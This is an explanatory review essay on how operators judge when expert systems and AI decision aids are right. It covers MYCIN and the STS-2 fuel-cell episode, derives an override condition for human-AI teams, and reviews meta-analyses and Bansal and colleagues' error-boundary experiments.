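# How interfaces can help operators predict when a knowledge-based system will be correct

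## Knowledge-based systems, their operators and the research question of the 1980s

A knowledge-based system is a program that gives advice or draws conclusions from stored knowledge of a subject, such as infectious disease or a spacecraft's power supply. In the 1980s this knowledge was mostly if-then rules that programmers had obtained from human specialists, so people also called the programs expert systems. The operator is the person who receives the advice and decides whether to act on it. The advice is sometimes wrong, so the program is more useful to operators who can tell when it is. In the 1980s researchers in human factors (the study of how people and machines work together) began to ask what an interface must show for operators to recognize wrong advice.

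### A pH meter on the second shuttle flight

The difficulty arises even with instruments far simpler than an expert system. In *Robustness and Transparency in Intelligent Systems*, Randall Davis (1987) recounts an episode from STS-2, the second US space shuttle flight, in November 1981. The shuttle's three fuel cells generated its electricity by combining hydrogen and oxygen in the presence of potassium hydroxide, which also produced water. The crew drank this water, so a meter at the outlet measured its pH to detect any potassium hydroxide leaking from the cells.

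Before launch the pH meters read high, which controllers treated as a familiar anomaly, though they had never explained it. The hydrogen and oxygen flow meters also read high at times, and controllers put that down to faulty sensors. Three hours into the flight, fuel cell 1 began to deliver less power. Low output and high pH both suggest that water has flooded a cell. Controllers considered purging the cell to drive the water out but decided against it, because potassium hydroxide might solidify in a purge line that all three cells shared. At 3 hours 25 minutes they asked the crew to test the water's pH by hand, but an hour later the crew were still too busy to do it. Output then dropped sharply, and at 4 hours 51 minutes the cell was off. Nearly an hour after that, engineers on the ground realised that the cell could conceivably explode, because pressure falling at different rates on its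 two sides might push bubbles of one gas into the other.

The analysis after the mission showed that the pH meter had been working correctly. A small particle had blocked a nozzle in the unit that removes water from the cell, and the water had backed up. Simon's *Space Shuttle Electrical Power Generation and Reactant Supply System* describes the same sequence, in which a blockage led to progressive flooding, which caused high pH and loss of voltage. Flight rules allowed only a minimum mission on two cells, and NASA's *40 Years Ago* records that the crew came home after 54 hours instead of the planned five days.

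It would be easy to call the controllers careless, and I think wrong.

Simon lists malfunctioning flow meters among the minor fuel-cell problems of the first shuttle flights, so controllers had some reason to distrust a meter. But they had to judge this particular pH reading with only a general belief about pH meters. A manual test would have settled the question, but it would have taken more crew time than was available. The controllers could also have checked for other signs that would be present if the reading were right, but those signs appeared only when the cell began to fail.

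Davis tells the story for another purpose, to show how engineers who understand a device can reason through an event that nobody planned for. If a program had reported that cell 1 was flooding, the controllers would have faced the same question of whether to believe it, but it would have been harder to answer. Users can learn the few ways a pH meter goes wrong, whereas a program's conclusion depends on many stored rules and assumptions, most of which the operator has never seen.

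### The operator and the decision aid

Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, describes an operator who watches a process through displays, acts on it through controls, and has a mental model of it, a set of beliefs about how it works. A separate decision aid answers the operator's questions and offers advice. The aid may be an expert system or another person; Sheridan's example is a coach shouting from beside the track. A computerised aid also contains a model of the process, which may differ from the operator's.

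The operator and the program also work from different information. In Sheridan's scheme, some measurements reach only the operator and others reach only the program. Disagreement between them is therefore ambiguous, because the program may have data that the operator lacks, or the operator may have noticed something that nobody entered into the program.

Sheridan also separates how definite a belief is from whether it is true. He measures knowledge as a reduction in uncertainty. If a process can be in four equally likely states and a model narrows these to one, the gain is log₂ 4 − log₂ 1 = 2 bits, even if that state is the wrong one. An operator cannot tell from a definite answer alone whether it is correct, so Sheridan needs a separate measure of how well a model's expectations match the truth.

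The early aids were used for unhurried work such as medical diagnosis and geological prospecting. Sheridan reports that by 1984 there were plans to use them in nuclear power plants, where an operator would have to judge the advice under time pressure and with lives at stake.

### Inside a rule-based system

The standard example is MYCIN, a program that Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford in the 1970s to diagnose bacterial infections and recommend drugs. Buchanan reports in *Expert Systems* that its conclusions were as good as those of infectious disease specialists at Stanford's medical centre. He also warns against expecting such a program to be infallible, because outside mathematics and logic specialists have no flawless methods, and a program that uses their methods has the same flaws.

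These methods are heuristics, or rules of thumb. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* explains the term using the example of a safe with three dials. Trying every combination is an algorithm, which takes a long time but is certain to open the safe. Listening for the tumblers to drop is a heuristic, which is usually much faster but sometimes useless.

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base stores facts and rules about the subject; the original MYCIN had 200 rules, according to *Details of the Consultation System*. The inference engine is general-purpose and applies those rules to the case at hand. Given the rules "if A, then B" and "if B, then C", an engine that uses forward chaining starts from the known fact A and derives B, then C. MYCIN mostly used backward chaining, which starts from a goal. To find out about C, it searched for a rule that concludes C, found that the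 rule required B, searched for a rule that concludes B, and then asked the doctor whether A was true.

A run of MYCIN that Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, prints in full shows the machinery at work. The patient has bacteria in the blood. The laboratory has found that the organism is rod-shaped, that it is Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and that it is facultative, which means that it grows with or without oxygen. The goal is to identify it. One rule that bears on the goal is Rule 184, which in plain words runs:

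> IF the organism's category is unknown, and the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative,
> THEN there is weak evidence (0.3) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

The number grades the strength of the evidence. Three of Rule 184's four conditions match the laboratory's findings at once. The fourth is that the organism's category, a broader family of bacteria, is unknown, so the engine checks the rules that could establish it. Rule 50 assigns an organism to the Enterobacteriaceae if it is rod-shaped, Gram-negative and facultative and the patient caught the infection in hospital. It fails on the hospital condition. Rule 116 applies when the Gram stain result is missing, and it fails too. The category therefore stays unknown, all four conditions hold, and the engine adds *Pseudomonas* to the list of probable causes.

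The expert in Davis's example rejects that answer. The organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, but the knowledge base lacked the rule needed to conclude this. Davis had removed the rule to demonstrate a program that helps experts find such faults. Once the expert supplies a rule covering infections of this kind in cultures from normally sterile sites, the program can identify the category and Rule 184 no longer applies.

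At every step of the faulty run, the program correctly applied a rule that the expert accepted. Nothing in the printed result indicated a problem, since *Pseudomonas* was listed beside *E. coli* in the same format. To suspect the answer, a reader would have had to learn that it depended on the category being unknown, and then see that someone with medical training could have worked the category out. Davis's expert began looking for the fault because he already knew that the answer was wrong. Most operators lack that advantage, because a doctor usually consults a program when he doesn't know the answer.

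### Brittleness

Someone can add a missing rule, but Davis thought that rule-based systems also had a deeper weakness, which he called brittleness. He meant that they perform well on problems that suit their rules exactly, but their performance can fall sharply when a problem changes slightly.

He traces this to the kind of knowledge that the rules record. An expert might say that a college student with fatigue, fever and a sore throat probably has mononucleosis. This rule is useful even if nobody can give the physiological reason for it. It records that certain findings and a certain disease go together but leaves out the cause. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey makes the related point that MYCIN's rules have to be justified by underlying models of disease.

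A system whose rules leave out causes can go wrong when a case almost matches a rule. Davis imagines a medical rule for patients between 17 and 21 years old, and a patient aged 16 years and 11 months. Any person would apply the rule anyway, knowing that bodies do not change overnight on a birthday. He compares this with a rule that a tax return is late if its postmark falls after April 15, where a single day past the limit does change the answer. Both rules compare a number with a cut-off, and nothing in their form shows that a near miss matters only in the second. The program has to treat them alike, because telling a trivial exception from an important one requires knowing why the cut-off exists.

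This makes a system's good track record a doubtful guide for its operator. A doctor who has watched a program succeed on twenty ordinary cases will expect it to succeed on a twenty-first that looks similar but differs in one detail that no rule mentions. Davis notes that people's skill tends to decline more gradually as problems get harder. The habits of trust that people learn from working with colleagues may therefore mislead them about a machine.

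More careful programming does not remove the problem. Davis points out that techniques for reliable software ensure that a program matches its specification, but a specification cannot cover an event that nobody foresaw. The traditional remedy is to hand unusual cases to people, and he doubts that this is enough in complex plants. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, so many alarms went off that they masked one another. On a later shuttle flight, STS-9, a single alarm triggered more than 250,000 times in three days. Davis prefers to give programs causal models of the devices they monitor, so that they can work out a response to a new situation. He concedes that every such model leaves something out and that any of its simplifications may turn out to be wrong. Even with a better program, the operator would still have to notice when it went wrong.

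### How the question became a research agenda

In a paper for a symposium on research needs for NASA's planned space station, Davis answered the operator's problem with transparency, the degree to which an observer can understand a system's operation. One of the established reasons he gives for transparency is that users gain enough understanding of the reasoning "so they know when to rely on the conclusions". He adds a reason of his own concerning override, the operator's decision to reject the advice and act on their own judgment. To find out whether a program's response rests on a false assumption, the operator first has to know the program's assumptions. Even a simple carbon dioxide alarm depends on a hidden assumption that the gas spreads evenly through the cabin. An operator who knows this can tell when a silent alarm is weak evidence that the air is safe.

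Davis could say why operators needed such information, but whether they would use it well was a question for psychologists. *Decision Making*, Baruch Fischhoff's 1987 chapter in the same volume, listed the research needed to answer it. "The key to using imperfect systems is understanding their imperfections," he wrote, and he coined the word metatransparency for the degree to which a system helps operators do so. He wanted to know how accurately operators judge the limits of their own understanding. Earlier studies had found that people's confidence rose only weakly with their knowledge and that the most common error was overconfidence. Such misjudgments could lead an operator to trust a system too far or take over from it too quickly.

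Fischhoff had mostly questions about override itself. He asked what cues prompt it, what operators do to confirm a suspicion, and how much of the system they then stop believing. He suggested a recorder, like the black box in an aircraft, that would let researchers compare what operators thought was happening with what really was, after successful operations as well as failures. Successful operations matter because a study of accidents alone would find the occasions when trust was misplaced but miss those when an operator rightly accepted the machine's advice, or rejected it for no good reason without causing an accident.

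The nuclear industry faced this question in practice. By 1988, when a US National Research Council panel on nuclear safety published the National Academies' *Human-System Interface Design*, developers had already built a prototype expert system to support decisions about emergency notification. Some power companies had also contracted for computerised aids, with mixed results among those in use. The panel asked how to avoid brittle problem-solving systems, and it gave its highest immediate priority in this area to tools for measuring how new aids affect the people and equipment around them. It wrote that there was "little understanding, at present, of what makes a person trust or distrust a machine", including the machine's advice and actions.

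For an interface designer, this agenda raises three questions. The first is what explanations should show operators, and in what format. Early systems such as MYCIN could show the rules behind a conclusion, but Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, judged that such edited traces helped the people debugging a knowledge base and were of limited value to most users.

Comprehensibility depends on the system's design as well as on the words on the screen. Buchanan advised builders to use the practitioners' vocabulary and methods wherever possible. Davis went further and argued that builders cannot add transparency to a finished design, because putting a complicated program on top of a complicated device only makes it harder to see which assumptions have failed. Neither had tested whether people who understand a system better also catch more of its errors.

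The last question is how to represent uncertainty. Fischhoff wanted machines to show how they had treated uncertainty and how definitive their recommendations were, in formats that suited people's natural ways of thinking. He left the choice of formats to later research. NASA continued some of this work. In *Making intelligent systems team players*, Malin, Schreckenghost and colleagues (1991) examined the agency's fault-management systems and recommended how to design the systems' interfaces.

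Most advice-giving programs today contain no hand-written rules. Engineers build a learned classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, by adjusting a large set of numbers until its outputs fit a collection of examples, and they train language models on text in a broadly similar way. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* recounts that MYCIN's medical experts could easily examine and criticise its rules, but a doctor cannot do the same with the numbers inside a trained model. The same design questions apply because operators still have to decide, case by case, whether to accept advice that is sometimes wrong, but explanation and comprehensibility are harder to achieve without readable rules. With no chain of rules to print, a designer has to produce an explanation by some other means, and it may misdescribe how the model reached its output. The designer also has to choose between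 a model simple enough to follow and one that may be more accurate. The question of how to express uncertainty has hardly changed. *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models* (Zukerman and Maruf, 2024) studies two ways of giving users the same figure, saying either that the AI is 90% confident or that it was correct in 180 cases out of 200.

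## Why operators need to predict the system's errors

Davis and Fischhoff both thought that the operator of an imperfect system has to know when to override it, but neither calculated what happens to an operator who doesn't. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 1989) shows with a short probability calculation that a person who weighs a good system's advice without being able to tell when it is wrong may do worse than the system alone, and may even do worse than they would without it.

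### A fallible aid and a cautious user

In their example, a decision aid is right 70% of the time and its user, working unaided, is right 60% of the time. The user knows that the aid makes mistakes, so he thinks about each recommendation and accepts half of them. When he rejects one, he has to solve the problem in the time that remains, and his accuracy drops to 40%. The share of correct decisions is then

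0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.55.

Accepting every recommendation would have given him 70%, and ignoring the aid 60%.

The argument holds only if the aid is fallible, the user exercises some discretion, and rejecting advice has some disadvantage. Nearly anything that gives advice is fallible. As for discretion, Lehner and colleagues doubted that people hand over decisions to an algorithm they know to be fallible, even when they also know it is more accurate than they are, although a sensible user might do so. A user who reads through an expert system's rules may learn something about the case that helps him afterwards, which would offset the disadvantage of rejecting its advice. Lehner and colleagues reply that the designer could have shown him the same analysis without any recommendation.

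The argument depends mostly on the premise that the user accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate. Lehner and colleagues treat this as the default. They argue that assuming otherwise means claiming that the less accurate problem solver can outperform the more accurate one before doing any work on the problem. That seems too strong, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and an operator may have information that never reached the program, as in Sheridan's scheme. Experiments are needed to determine how well people tell right advice from wrong.

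A moderate ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones may still not be enough. A user who accepts 70% of the right recommendations and 30% of the wrong ones gets 66% of the decisions right. The paper counts this as an improvement, and it does beat the 60% he gets unaided, but he would have done better by accepting every recommendation.

In two other examples, the pair does better than either partner alone. In one, the aid is right only 55% of the time, and the user accepts 90% of its right recommendations and 10% of its wrong ones. Together they are right 68% of the time. In the other, the aid is right 70% of the time. The user cannot judge the aid, but he can predict with 70% accuracy whether he would solve a problem himself, and he uses the aid whenever he expects to fail. Together they are right 74% of the time, provided that the prediction takes no time and that they make their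 mistakes independently. The most they could reach is 88%, the share of cases in which at least one of them is right.

Lehner and colleagues conclude that a user who cannot tell good advice from bad should either always accept the aid's advice or always ignore it. To help users tell the difference, they suggest giving them an accurate mental model of the aid, programming the aid to flag recommendations made without important data, and teaching users about their own overconfidence. They also remark that few designers try to help users identify when an aid is likely to fail, and that developers who want people to adopt a product are unlikely to advertise its weaknesses.

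### The override condition

These examples change several quantities at once, which obscures how much discrimination an operator needs. A simpler calculation shows this. Suppose the operator and the system each reach an answer, and the operator overrides the system by using their own. Overriding then affects whether the result is correct only when exactly one of the two answers is right.

Let *a* be the share of all cases in which only the system is right, and *u* the share in which only the operator is right. Let *r* be the operator's override rate in the first group and *q* the override rate in the second. Every override in the first group replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and every override in the second does the reverse. So

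accuracy of the pair = accuracy of the system − *ar* + *uq*.

The pair beats the system alone only if *uq* is greater than *ar*, which is the same as

*q*/*r* > *a*/*u*.

The operator has to override correctable errors at a higher rate than good advice. The ratio of those two rates must be at least the ratio of good advice to correctable errors among the system's answers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent formula for people advised by an AI system.

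This condition explains the disappointing 66% above. If the user is right 40% of the time after rejecting advice, *a* is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and *u* is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so he needs to reject wrong advice at 3.5 times the rate he rejects right advice. He rejects 70% of the wrong advice and 30% of the right advice, a ratio of only 2.3.

Suppose a stronger system is right 90% of the time and an operator is right 70% of the time, with two possible answers and independent errors. Then *a* = 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and *u* = 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, so the operator needs a ratio of about 3.9 to match the system alone. An operator who overrides 60% of the correctable errors and 30% of the good advice has a ratio of 2, and the pair is right 90 − 8.1 + 4.2 = 86.1% of the time. He is twice as likely to reject bad advice as good, but good advice that he might wrongly reject is almost four times as common as errors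 he could correct. If he can cut his mistaken overrides to 10% of the good advice, the pair reaches 91.5%.

The difference *a* − *u* equals the difference between the system's accuracy and the operator's, because the cases that both get right cancel out. The ratio *a*/*u* is then 1 plus that difference divided by *u*. A better system increases the difference and usually reduces *u*, so the demand on the operator rises steeply. If the system in the example improves from 90% to 99% accuracy, the ratio needed rises from 3.9 to about 42.

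The pair can much more easily beat the operator working alone. It scores 86.1%, compared with the operator's 70%. Even an operator who tossed a coin to decide whether to accept the advice would score 80%. Better performance with a system than without it is therefore only weak evidence that people can tell its good advice from its bad.

### When both make the same mistakes

The example assumed that the operator's errors have nothing to do with the system's. This is often unrealistic, because a case with poor data or misleading symptoms is hard for everyone. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the share of cases that both get wrong as

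*e*₁*e*₂ + ρ√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)),

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. With error rates of 10% and 30%, a correlation of 0.3 raises this share from 3% to 7.1%. That leaves only 2.9% of cases in which the operator could correct the system, and the ratio needed doubles to about 8. The table shows the accuracy of the pair for operators of different skill.

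| Correctable errors overridden (*q*) | Good advice overridden (*r*) | Accuracy, independent errors | Accuracy, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| 60% | 30% | 86.1% | 84.9% |
| 60% | 10% | 91.5% | 89.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 97.0% | 92.9% |

The operator in the third row, who improved on the system when errors were independent, now makes its results slightly worse with the same override rates. At a correlation of about 0.51, the operator is wrong in every case that the system gets wrong, so no override can help. Guo and colleagues also derive a correlation threshold beyond which no rule for combining two answers and their confidence levels can beat the better partner. But their simple formula is exact only near chance accuracy, so it does not give the exact threshold for a 90/70 case like this one.

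Lehner and colleagues considered the extreme case in which the aid solves every problem the user could solve. They called the effect of this dependence small, but their comparison hides most of it, because they also raised the user's accuracy after a rejection from 40% to 60% in the calculation with shared errors. If that accuracy is 60% in both calculations, shared errors lower the pair's accuracy from 74% to 67%, below the aid's own 70%. They rightly concluded that it may be a mistake to design decision aids to mimic human experts.

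Shared errors have also been a problem in real experiments. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. When participants could see the model's confidence, they followed it more in the cases where its confidence was higher, but their final decisions were no more accurate. The cases where the model had low confidence were also hard for the participants, so using their own answers instead did not help.

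Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found the same difficulty on a broader set of questions, from graduate-level science to spotting deception. The language model GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% correctly, and the majority answer of several laypeople was right 49.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the laypeople would have been right and the model wrong on about 15.5% of the questions, but this happened on only 8.9%. The best rule for choosing between the two answers used the model's confidence and the laypeople's. It was 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the model alone, a difference too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

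### Do people and AI systems beat the better partner?

The largest body of evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. It includes 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To put different tasks on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation.

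The human-AI combinations did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). This is what the override condition would lead us to expect if operators only weakly distinguish the system's correct outputs from its errors. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Adding an explanation or a confidence level to that output made no significant difference on average.

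The result reversed when the people were better than the AI at the task. In those experiments the combination beat both partners (*g* = 0.46), whereas it fell well short of the AI when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study by Cabrera and others that used the same interface for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
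| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Part of this could be stubbornness. People who mostly keep their own answers will stay close to their own accuracy, which does little harm if they are more accurate than the AI and a lot if they aren't. But stubbornness cannot raise a pair's accuracy from 81% to 90%. That gain requires people to recognise when the AI is right and they are wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust advice about it. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) found something similar in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, where volunteers judged whether blood was flowing or stalled in videos of mouse brains. The most proficient could generally tell when to follow the AI, while novices improved but remained less accurate than it.

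The results also differed significantly between two kinds of task. Combinations showed a loss in performance when people chose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27). They seemed to show a gain when people created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), but with only 34 such comparisons, this gain could be due to chance. The experiments also varied enormously, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular system. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

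In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) update their earlier work with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier set. Their results suggest that the problem has not faded as AI has improved. People again did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), but in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). Removing the outlying experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20. AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only small samples, so individual entries may be wrong. Results were better where people and AI divided the work, which reduces the need for either to judge a complete answer from the other.

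Berger and colleagues' work makes it possible to test the override condition. They pooled ten datasets on two-way decisions, such as whether a skin lesion is cancerous or a video is fake, with more than 41,000 human judgements in total. In 21% of cases the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong, and in 13% the person was right and the AI was wrong. To match the AI alone, people therefore needed to reject wrong advice about 1.6 times as often as right advice (21/13). In these cases they kept their own answer against right advice 66% of the time and against wrong advice 80% of the time, a ratio of 1.2. Overrides lost 13.9 percentage points of accuracy and gained 10.4, which left the advised person about 3.5 points below the AI alone, although advised people did beat the AI in some datasets. Lehner and colleagues had assumed, for lack of evidence, that people accept right and wrong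 advice at the same rate, and these averages suggest that they were not far off.

### Perhaps people had no chance to learn

The strongest objection to the pessimistic reading is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI fails. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

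The human and system together tended to outperform the better of the two alone when participants received both explanations and feedback (*g* = 0.30), but clearly did worse when participants received explanations without feedback (*g* = −0.31). This difference makes sense because people can use explanations to find a pattern in the system's errors only if they learn which answers were wrong. But the favourable estimate comes from just 24 comparisons, and its range of uncertainty includes zero. No study in the set varied only feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the result.

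The challenge concerns how permanent the losses are, not the arithmetic. If it is right, an operator can reach the necessary ratio with enough experience of the right kind, but many operators get little of it. A doctor may not learn for months whether a diagnosis was correct, and Berger and colleagues themselves note that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning.

### Letting the system decide alone

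If people advised by a good system tend to do worse than the system alone, the obvious remedy is to let the system decide. Lehner and colleagues wrote that an aid may be most beneficial "as an automated decision maker". Evidence from bail hearings, where a judge sees an algorithm's recommendation before deciding whether to release a defendant, gives this idea some support. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these overrides were no better than random.

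The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, according to the working-paper version of *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, so removing every judge's discretion would prevent good overrides as well as bad ones. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judging, suggests that such judges may be better at picking out the relevant signals from additional information, but cautions that the evidence covers only 62 judges.

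A second reply is that a system's measured accuracy applies only to the kinds of cases it was tested on, and brittle systems do worse on unfamiliar ones. If the 90% system fell to 60% on a new kind of case while the operator stayed at 70%, *a*/*u* would drop to about 0.64, and even random overrides would help. This is a sound reason not to automate because of a test score alone, but it doesn't show that operators will make up for the system's errors. *Confirmation bias* describes a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues that looked for this benefit, using examples unlike the AI's training data. On three difficult tasks, people working with the AI still did not outperform the AI alone.

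Some errors also do more harm than others. Suppose that accepting a piece of wrong advice does *k* times as much harm as rejecting a piece of right advice, for example because a missed tumour is worse than an unnecessary scan. The condition becomes *q*/*r* > *a*/(*ku*). In the 90/70 example with *k* = 4, the ratio needed falls from 3.9 to just under 1. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this as a reason to keep people involved where errors are rare but very harmful, even if the AI is more accurate on average. This reason applies only if people catch those errors.

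Designers can also automate some of the cases. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team gave AI assistance to radiologists reading chest X-rays. The assistance did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave the AI's output too little weight. Rajpurkar proposed that the AI handle the cases in which it is confident and leave the rest to clinicians. Operators would then not have to judge most of the advice, but the system's confidence would have to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the model's confidence did this poorly, and on the questions about deception it gave no indication of whether the model was right.

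### Using the system as a second reader

People could also decide first and use the system only as a check. The override condition concerns only cases where the person and the system disagree, so changing the order does not change *a* or *u* as long as the person's first answer is independent. Someone still has to settle each disagreement, but the designer can change who settles it and what that person has seen.

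Berger and colleagues tested an arrangement in which a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person, who knows neither answer, breaks any tie. They simulated it by combining judgements that people had made without AI help. It beat the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises one person, in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. When the person and the AI disagreed and the AI was right, the tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time, whereas advised people gave up their own answer only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker rejected its answer 47% of the time, compared with 80% for advised people, but these disagreements were less common.

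In the override formula, those figures give *r* = 29% and *q* = 47%, again a ratio of about 1.6. That is almost exactly the ratio needed, so on average the arrangement performs about as well as the AI alone. It avoids most of the loss caused by people who receive the AI's advice, but it needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. It also depends on people being able to do the task. In detecting fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were barely better than chance, advice with explanations sometimes worked better.

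Some evidence favours considering the operator's and the system's judgements together. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one passed the case to the other.

### Keeping an operator for the sake of responsibility

The last objection is that there are reasons besides accuracy to have a person in charge. *User-Interaction with Self-Learning Systems* (Tolcott, Lehner and Mullin, 1989) observed that military commanders and managers are reluctant to give up their role in decisions because they have both authority and responsibility. Courts can hold a human expert to account but not an algorithm, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight in high-stakes uses. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) adds that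 people may see a human decision as more legitimate, and that a judge can step in when the data contain an error or a case is unusual.

*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that what matters in clinical practice is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians without it, not whether they outperform the AI alone. That is a fair test of whether to introduce a system into a hospital that will keep its physicians anyway. But passing it doesn't show that the physician is an effective safeguard, because an operator who tossed a coin to choose between their own answer and the system's would also pass if the system were more accurate than they were.

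A society may reasonably accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for accountability, and we can at least calculate that loss from the override condition. In the 90/70 example, the operator who lowers the pair's accuracy to 86.1% causes 39 additional wrong decisions in every thousand. It is less clear whether people get the accountability they expect in return. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers often discuss accountability but rarely test it. An operator who has no way to recognise wrong advice can be blamed for the resulting error but can't prevent it.

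*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) makes this argument against laws that rely on human overseers. It cites evidence that people are poor at judging algorithmic outputs, that police follow incorrect advice even when their task is to oversee the algorithm, and that judges' overrides often lead to needless detention. It also describes an exception, in which staff using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a child-welfare algorithm, overrode many of its errors.

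## What predicting correctness means and how it is measured

To meet the override condition, an operator has to know something about where the system fails. Researchers have measured this knowledge in many ways, but some of their measures capture something else, such as how well people can guess the system's next answer or how much they like using it.

### The error boundary

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, define what there is to know. Let *x* be a case and *h*(*x*) the system's output for it. The error boundary is the function

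*f*: (*x*, *h*(*x*)) → {true, false},

which is true when the output is correct for that case and false when it is wrong. The operator's mental model is a similar function, *m*: *x*′ → {true, false}, which marks the cases the operator trusts the system to get right. Here *x*′ contains only the features that the operator can see, which, as in Sheridan's scheme, may differ from the system's. Wherever *m* differs from *f*, the operator is liable to accept a wrong answer or reject a right one.

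Parsimony is how simply someone can state the error boundary. Bansal and colleagues imagine a program that predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital, and that errs on

(old AND high blood pressure) OR (young AND low blood pressure).

This statement contains two pairs of conditions. A program that erred only on young patients with low blood pressure would have a more parsimonious error boundary.

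The less reliably a rule separates a program's errors from its correct answers, the more stochastic its error boundary is. If the program is wrong for every young patient with low blood pressure and right for everyone else, the boundary is non-stochastic. If it is right for a tenth of those patients, the boundary is more stochastic, and a doctor who has learned the pattern will sometimes reject a good prediction. Some of this unpredictability comes from the outcome itself, and some from a model that gets borderline cases wrong because it was kept simple. It can also arise because the operator cannot see the feature that separates the failures from the successes. An interface designer can address this last cause by displaying that feature, which may reveal a pattern in errors that looked random.

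### An experiment with an assembly line

Bansal and colleagues tested these properties with a game in which objects passed along an assembly line and participants decided whether each was defective. An AI system named Marvin recommended an answer, which participants could accept or replace by pressing a "compute" button. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16, and pressing the button earned nothing. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so participants could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong, not by becoming good at spotting defects.

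The researchers hired 25 people for each condition through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. On average, participants came closer to the best possible score as they played, but learning could be uneven. In one participant's game, Marvin was wrong about small circles of any colour. She first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She learned to override those too, but later lost money again by accepting its answer on a small red circle. After that mistake she worked out that the errors depended on both size and shape, and she played perfectly from then on.

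Participants scored higher when one combination of two conditions (red and square, for example) described Marvin's errors than when it took two such combinations. Scores were lower when the objects had more visible features. But adding conditions to a single combination raised scores, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the errors becoming more specific. The longer description is less parsimonious by their definition, so parsimony alone does not make an error boundary easy to work with.

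To test stochasticity, they varied how often Marvin was wrong about objects that matched the description and about objects that did not:

| Wrong on matching objects | Wrong on other objects | Share of participants choosing the best action |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Rose with practice |
| 85% | 0% | Rose with practice |
| 70% | 0% | Rose with practice |
| 85% | 15% | Stayed near half |

The payments may explain part of the apparent failure to learn in the last row. Accepting Marvin's answer earned money on average only if he was more than 80% likely to be right, because 4 × 0.8 = 16 × 0.2. For a non-matching object, accepting his answer always earned 4 cents in the first three conditions, but averaged only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent in the last. A participant in that condition who gave up and pressed the button every time therefore lost very little. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring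 quarter of participants to exclude people who were not trying, but this may have excluded some who tried and never found the pattern.

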